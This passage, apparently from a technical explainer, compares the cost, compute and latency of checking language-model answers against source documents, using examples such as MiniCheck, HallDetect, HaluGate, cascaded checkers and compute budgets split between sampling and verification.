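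Separate requests that check claims against the same document can also share the work of processing it. The provider stores the results, and later requests that begin with the same text reuse them. Reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price. Storing it costs extra. According to Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, and storing it for an hour costs twice the ordinary price.

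For the water utility's 32,000-token review and an answer with 30 claims, 30 separate requests to Fable, each with the whole review, would cost about $7.70. Reusing the stored review, with the same 25% surcharge for storage, would reduce that to a little over 50 cents. A single request with all 30 claims would cost under 30 cents, but the model would have to keep track of 30 judgements at once. Batch processing is also half price on the rate card and suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as checking an archive overnight.

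### Money, computation and delay

The price of a check, the computation it uses and the time it takes do not always rise in proportion. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured computation and time on contest mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model running on a single graphics card took 273 seconds to write one solution and 288 seconds to write four in parallel, although four solutions take about four times as much computation as one.

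They then compared a 1.5-billion-parameter checker that returns only a score with a 32-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning, using 32 solutions per problem.

| Task | Arithmetic operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each solution once | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Reasoning about each solution twice | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

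Scoring added 2% to the computation but only 0.1% to the time, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in one pass. Writing needs a new pass for every token, and each pass has to wait for the one before. Even a single round of written reasoning took 76 times as much computation as scoring, though much of that difference is because the reasoning checker is about 21 times as large as the scoring model.

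The low-compute checker performed poorly by itself. On the 2025 problems, its top-scored solution was correct 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining the checker's scores with the vote raised accuracy to 69.1%. The best combination gave each distinct answer its average score, minus a penalty that was larger for answers with few votes.

### MiniCheck's price comparison, then and now

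In 2024, checking the 13,000 claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $0.24 with the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 cost rose to $161 when GPT-4 rewrote the claims first, and to $212 when it split them into facts.

One can redo the comparison from the benchmark's size. Its documents and claims contain about 7.7 million words, which comes to roughly 10.5 million tokens once a short prompt is added for each claim.

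| Checker | Verdict only | With 300 tokens of reasoning per claim |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770M (2024 hardware price) | $0.24 | not applicable |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about $11 | about $30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about $87 | about $240 |

The best large models are much stronger than GPT-4 was, but using one for this job costs about as much as before. What has changed is that a cheap commercial model now does it for a tenth of GPT-4's price. (GPT-3.5 was cheaper still in 2024, at $4.75, but much less accurate than MiniCheck.)

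The $0.24 is also a best case, because it covers 18 minutes on a graphics card that cost $0.80 an hour and was busy the whole time. Renting that card around the clock would cost about $580 a month, which would pay for almost 700,000 checks by Haiku. A service that needs fewer checks a month than that would save money by using Haiku, unless it could share the card or rent it by the minute.

Small checkers have also grown, and the leading ones on the current leaderboard have 27 billion parameters, so a "small" checker may no longer cost only a few cents. In the 2024 comparison, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model needed two GPUs and cost $7.39, about 30 times as much as MiniCheck.

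### Counting calls in HallDetect

HallDetect uses a large model only to split the answer into claims, then checks them with a 435-million-parameter encoder. Oukelmoun and colleagues compare its calls with those of two other methods.

| Method | Generations by the large model | What the large model reads | Passes by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallDetect | 1 | The answer | Up to 31 per claim |
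| AI judge with reasoning | 1 | The source and the answer | None |
| Comparing five new summaries | 5 | The source | 5 |

HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, so an answer needs no more than 310 encoder passes. The table doesn't count the tokens in those passes, which makes the system appear to use very little computation. Every sentence of the source appears in five chunks of different sizes, so for ten claims the encoder may process the source 50 times. For a 1,000-token news article, that is 50,000 tokens. After adjusting for model size, this is about as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter judge would need for 2,700 tokens, which is probably enough to read the article and write several hundred words of reasoning.

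HallDetect may still be faster, because the encoder's passes can run in parallel. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure time or energy, and they acknowledge that a single call to a long-context model that reuses the processed source might be more efficient.

### Skipping checks that aren't needed

Before generating anything, a system can check whether the source contains the answer to a question. If it doesn't, the system can save the compute needed to write an answer and check it. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, trained small encoders to predict whether a document contains the answer. The encoders were about as accurate as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and orders of magnitude faster. But when an encoder wrongly predicts that the answer is missing, the system turns away a question that the document could have answered.

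Many requests, such as for a poem, contain no facts to check. vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, built a system called HaluGate that handles these separately:

1. A small classifier takes about 12 milliseconds to decide whether the request calls for facts. If not, the answer passes without a check.
2. If the request does call for facts but the system has no source text, the answer goes out with a warning that nobody has verified it.
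3. Otherwise, a tagger marks the words in the answer that the source doesn't support.
4. An entailment model examines only the marked passages. It drops the flag if the source does support the passage, and otherwise labels the passage as contradicted or unverifiable.

According to vLLM, a full check typically adds 76 milliseconds. That figure must be for short sources, because the tagger alone takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens and 365 on 16,000. Both tagger times are short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM reports for generating an answer.

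vLLM reports that skipping non-factual requests makes the system 72.2% more efficient when about 35% of requests are non-factual. That figure is hard to accept, because skipping 35% of the checks can save at most 35% of the checking time. With 4,000-token sources, skipping them would save about 25% of the time once the classifier is included (12 + 0.65 × 125 = 93 milliseconds per request, instead of 125).

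### Sending some claims to a larger checker

A system can also let a small checker judge every claim and ask a larger one about some of them. If the share of claims sent on is u, then

cost per claim = cost of small check + u × cost of large check

If MiniCheck checked every claim in LLM-AggreFact and sent 10% of them to Fable, the bill would be about $9, compared with $87 for sending them all to Fable. The important choice is which claims to send.

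HaluGate sends only the passages its tagger flags to a second model. This keeps u low and removes false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the tagger missed. vLLM reports that the tagger alone misses nearly half of all errors.

Another option is to send the larger checker the claims with middling scores, such as 0.1 to 0.9. It can then correct both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but only if the small checker tends to be unsure when it is wrong. That is doubtful for MiniCheck, since most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1. If 60% of the small checker's errors have middling scores, even a perfect larger checker would miss the other 40%. A labelled sample would show this share before anyone builds the system. Where a missed error would do serious harm, it is safer to accept only claims with very high scores and send on the rest, though u may then be large.

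### Stopping at the first accepted answer

A system that submits any answer its checker accepts gains nothing by continuing to draw once it has one. If the checker accepts each answer with probability s, the average number of draws, up to a limit of N, is

(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) / s

In the earlier resampling example, s was 0.41. With early stopping and a limit of 16, the system would draw only 2.4 answers on average and be right as often as if it drew all 16. But it has to draw them one after another, so a user with a hard question may wait much longer than if all 16 ran in parallel. Drawing in groups of three or four is a reasonable compromise. Early stopping doesn't suit a system that takes a vote or submits the top-scored answer, because both need the full set of answers.

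The saving is smaller when many problems are too hard for the models. In Iyengar's simulations with programming-contest problems, stopping early saved from 5% of the smallest budget to 25% of the largest and changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The models never solved most of these problems, so the checker often had no correct solution to accept. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems, and choosing the most promising generator for each new draw, raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

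### More samples or more checking?

How to divide a compute budget matters when each check involves a long piece of reasoning. It hardly matters when the checker only returns a score, because scoring every answer takes so little compute. For example, a 400-million-parameter encoder could replace Weaver's panel of checkers with little loss of accuracy.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the total cost as

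C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With λ = 2, a budget that pays for 63 unchecked solutions pays for 21 with one check each, or 7 with four checks each.

Earlier studies had compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, which made checking look efficient. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting's accuracy. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the computation used for checking, voting was more accurate at low budgets. The table shows how much more computation checking needed than voting to match voting's accuracy and to beat its best result.

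| Generator and test | To match voting | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, 2025 contest problems | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems. Checking was most useful on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority. A fine-tuned checker needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that an untrained one needed to reach the same accuracy.

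For compute budgets (C) large enough to justify checking, Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for Llama-3.1-8B: the best number of solutions grows as C⁰·⁵⁷ and the best number of checks per solution as C⁰·³⁹. By this rule, a system with ten times the budget should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

A checker can also examine a solution while the model is still writing it. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how often the checker runs. Checking less often became more competitive as the budget grew, and sometimes raised accuracy while using less computation.

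### Planning from a labelled pilot

Exponents fitted to one model and one test may not hold for others. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replaces them with a small trial on the user's own problems:

1. The generators answer a set of problems with known solutions, typically 32 times each, and the checker judges every answer.
2. The planner estimates how much the problems vary in difficulty, how often the generators fail on the same ones, and how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers.
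3. It uses the success formula for resampling, extended to cover these correlations, to predict the result of every option within the budget. An option specifies the generators, the number of answers, and the number of votes or the threshold.
4. It picks the option with the highest prediction.

Iyengar tested the plans on new problems and compared each with the option that was best in hindsight. The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over budgets, for the settings where each rule did best and worst.

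| Rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from the pilot | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Always use the strongest generator | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted | 0.05 | 12.0 |
| One judge's vote per answer | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Nine judges' votes per answer | 1.7 | 3.8 |

Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The 12-point losses exaggerate the rules' weakness because they come from small budgets on MATH, where a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the whole budget and both rules produced no answer. A sensible user would have switched to a smaller model, as the planner did. The planner's figures are for a well-chosen version of the method in each setting. On software problems, a simpler version that ignored how the checker's accuracy varied between problems lost 2.4 points.

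The planner doesn't need accurate forecasts, only a good ranking. Let e be the forecast for an option minus its true success rate. Then

loss ≤ e(chosen option) − e(best option)

If every forecast is 5 points too high, the ranking of the options doesn't change, so the planner still picks the best one. On programming problems, the planner's largest forecasting errors averaged 3 to 9 points depending on the budget, but the resulting plans lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

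A pilot also takes resources. The one for MATH used about 10,000 answers, 32 from each of five generators on each of 64 problems. A program can grade those, but people would have to label claims about a utility's reviews, so a pilot for that job makes sense only if the system will run many times. The pilot also has to use the generators and problems of the real system. When Iyengar calibrated on the oldest software agents in a collection, small pilots badly underestimated what later agents could do.

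Most of the models in both studies, including Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier. The multipliers in Singhi and colleagues' table have probably changed since then, but it is unclear in which direction, because newer generators make fewer errors and newer checkers are better at finding them. A new pilot would measure the current multipliers.

### When to buy a stronger generator

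Fable costs eight times as much per token as Haiku, so one answer from Fable costs as much as eight equally long answers from Haiku. In the earlier resampling example, eight tries with an imperfect checker raised the generator's success rate from 30% to 65%, just under the ceiling of 66%. If the stronger model is right more than 66% of the time on its first try, it is the better buy, however cheap the weaker one is. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, eight tries would succeed 92% of the time, so the stronger model would have to be right more than 92% of the time to beat them.

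On programming problems, Iyengar found that always using the strongest generator was the best policy when the price per token was the same for every model or grew only with the square root of model size. When prices grew faster than that, this policy lost about 0.9 points.

For answers based on documents, a better generator often costs little compared with the checking. If the generator reads 3,000 tokens of source text and writes a 200-token biography, the cost is $0.004 with Haiku and $0.032 with Fable. Having Fable check Haiku's biography, with 205 separate checks, would add $1.03. Having Fable write the biography and the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck check it would cost less than $0.04 in total at the 2024 hardware price, or about $0.12 if Fable also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. Unless the larger generator makes just as many unsupported claims, it is the first thing to pay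 for here, ahead of any checking, and having a large model judge every claim should come last.
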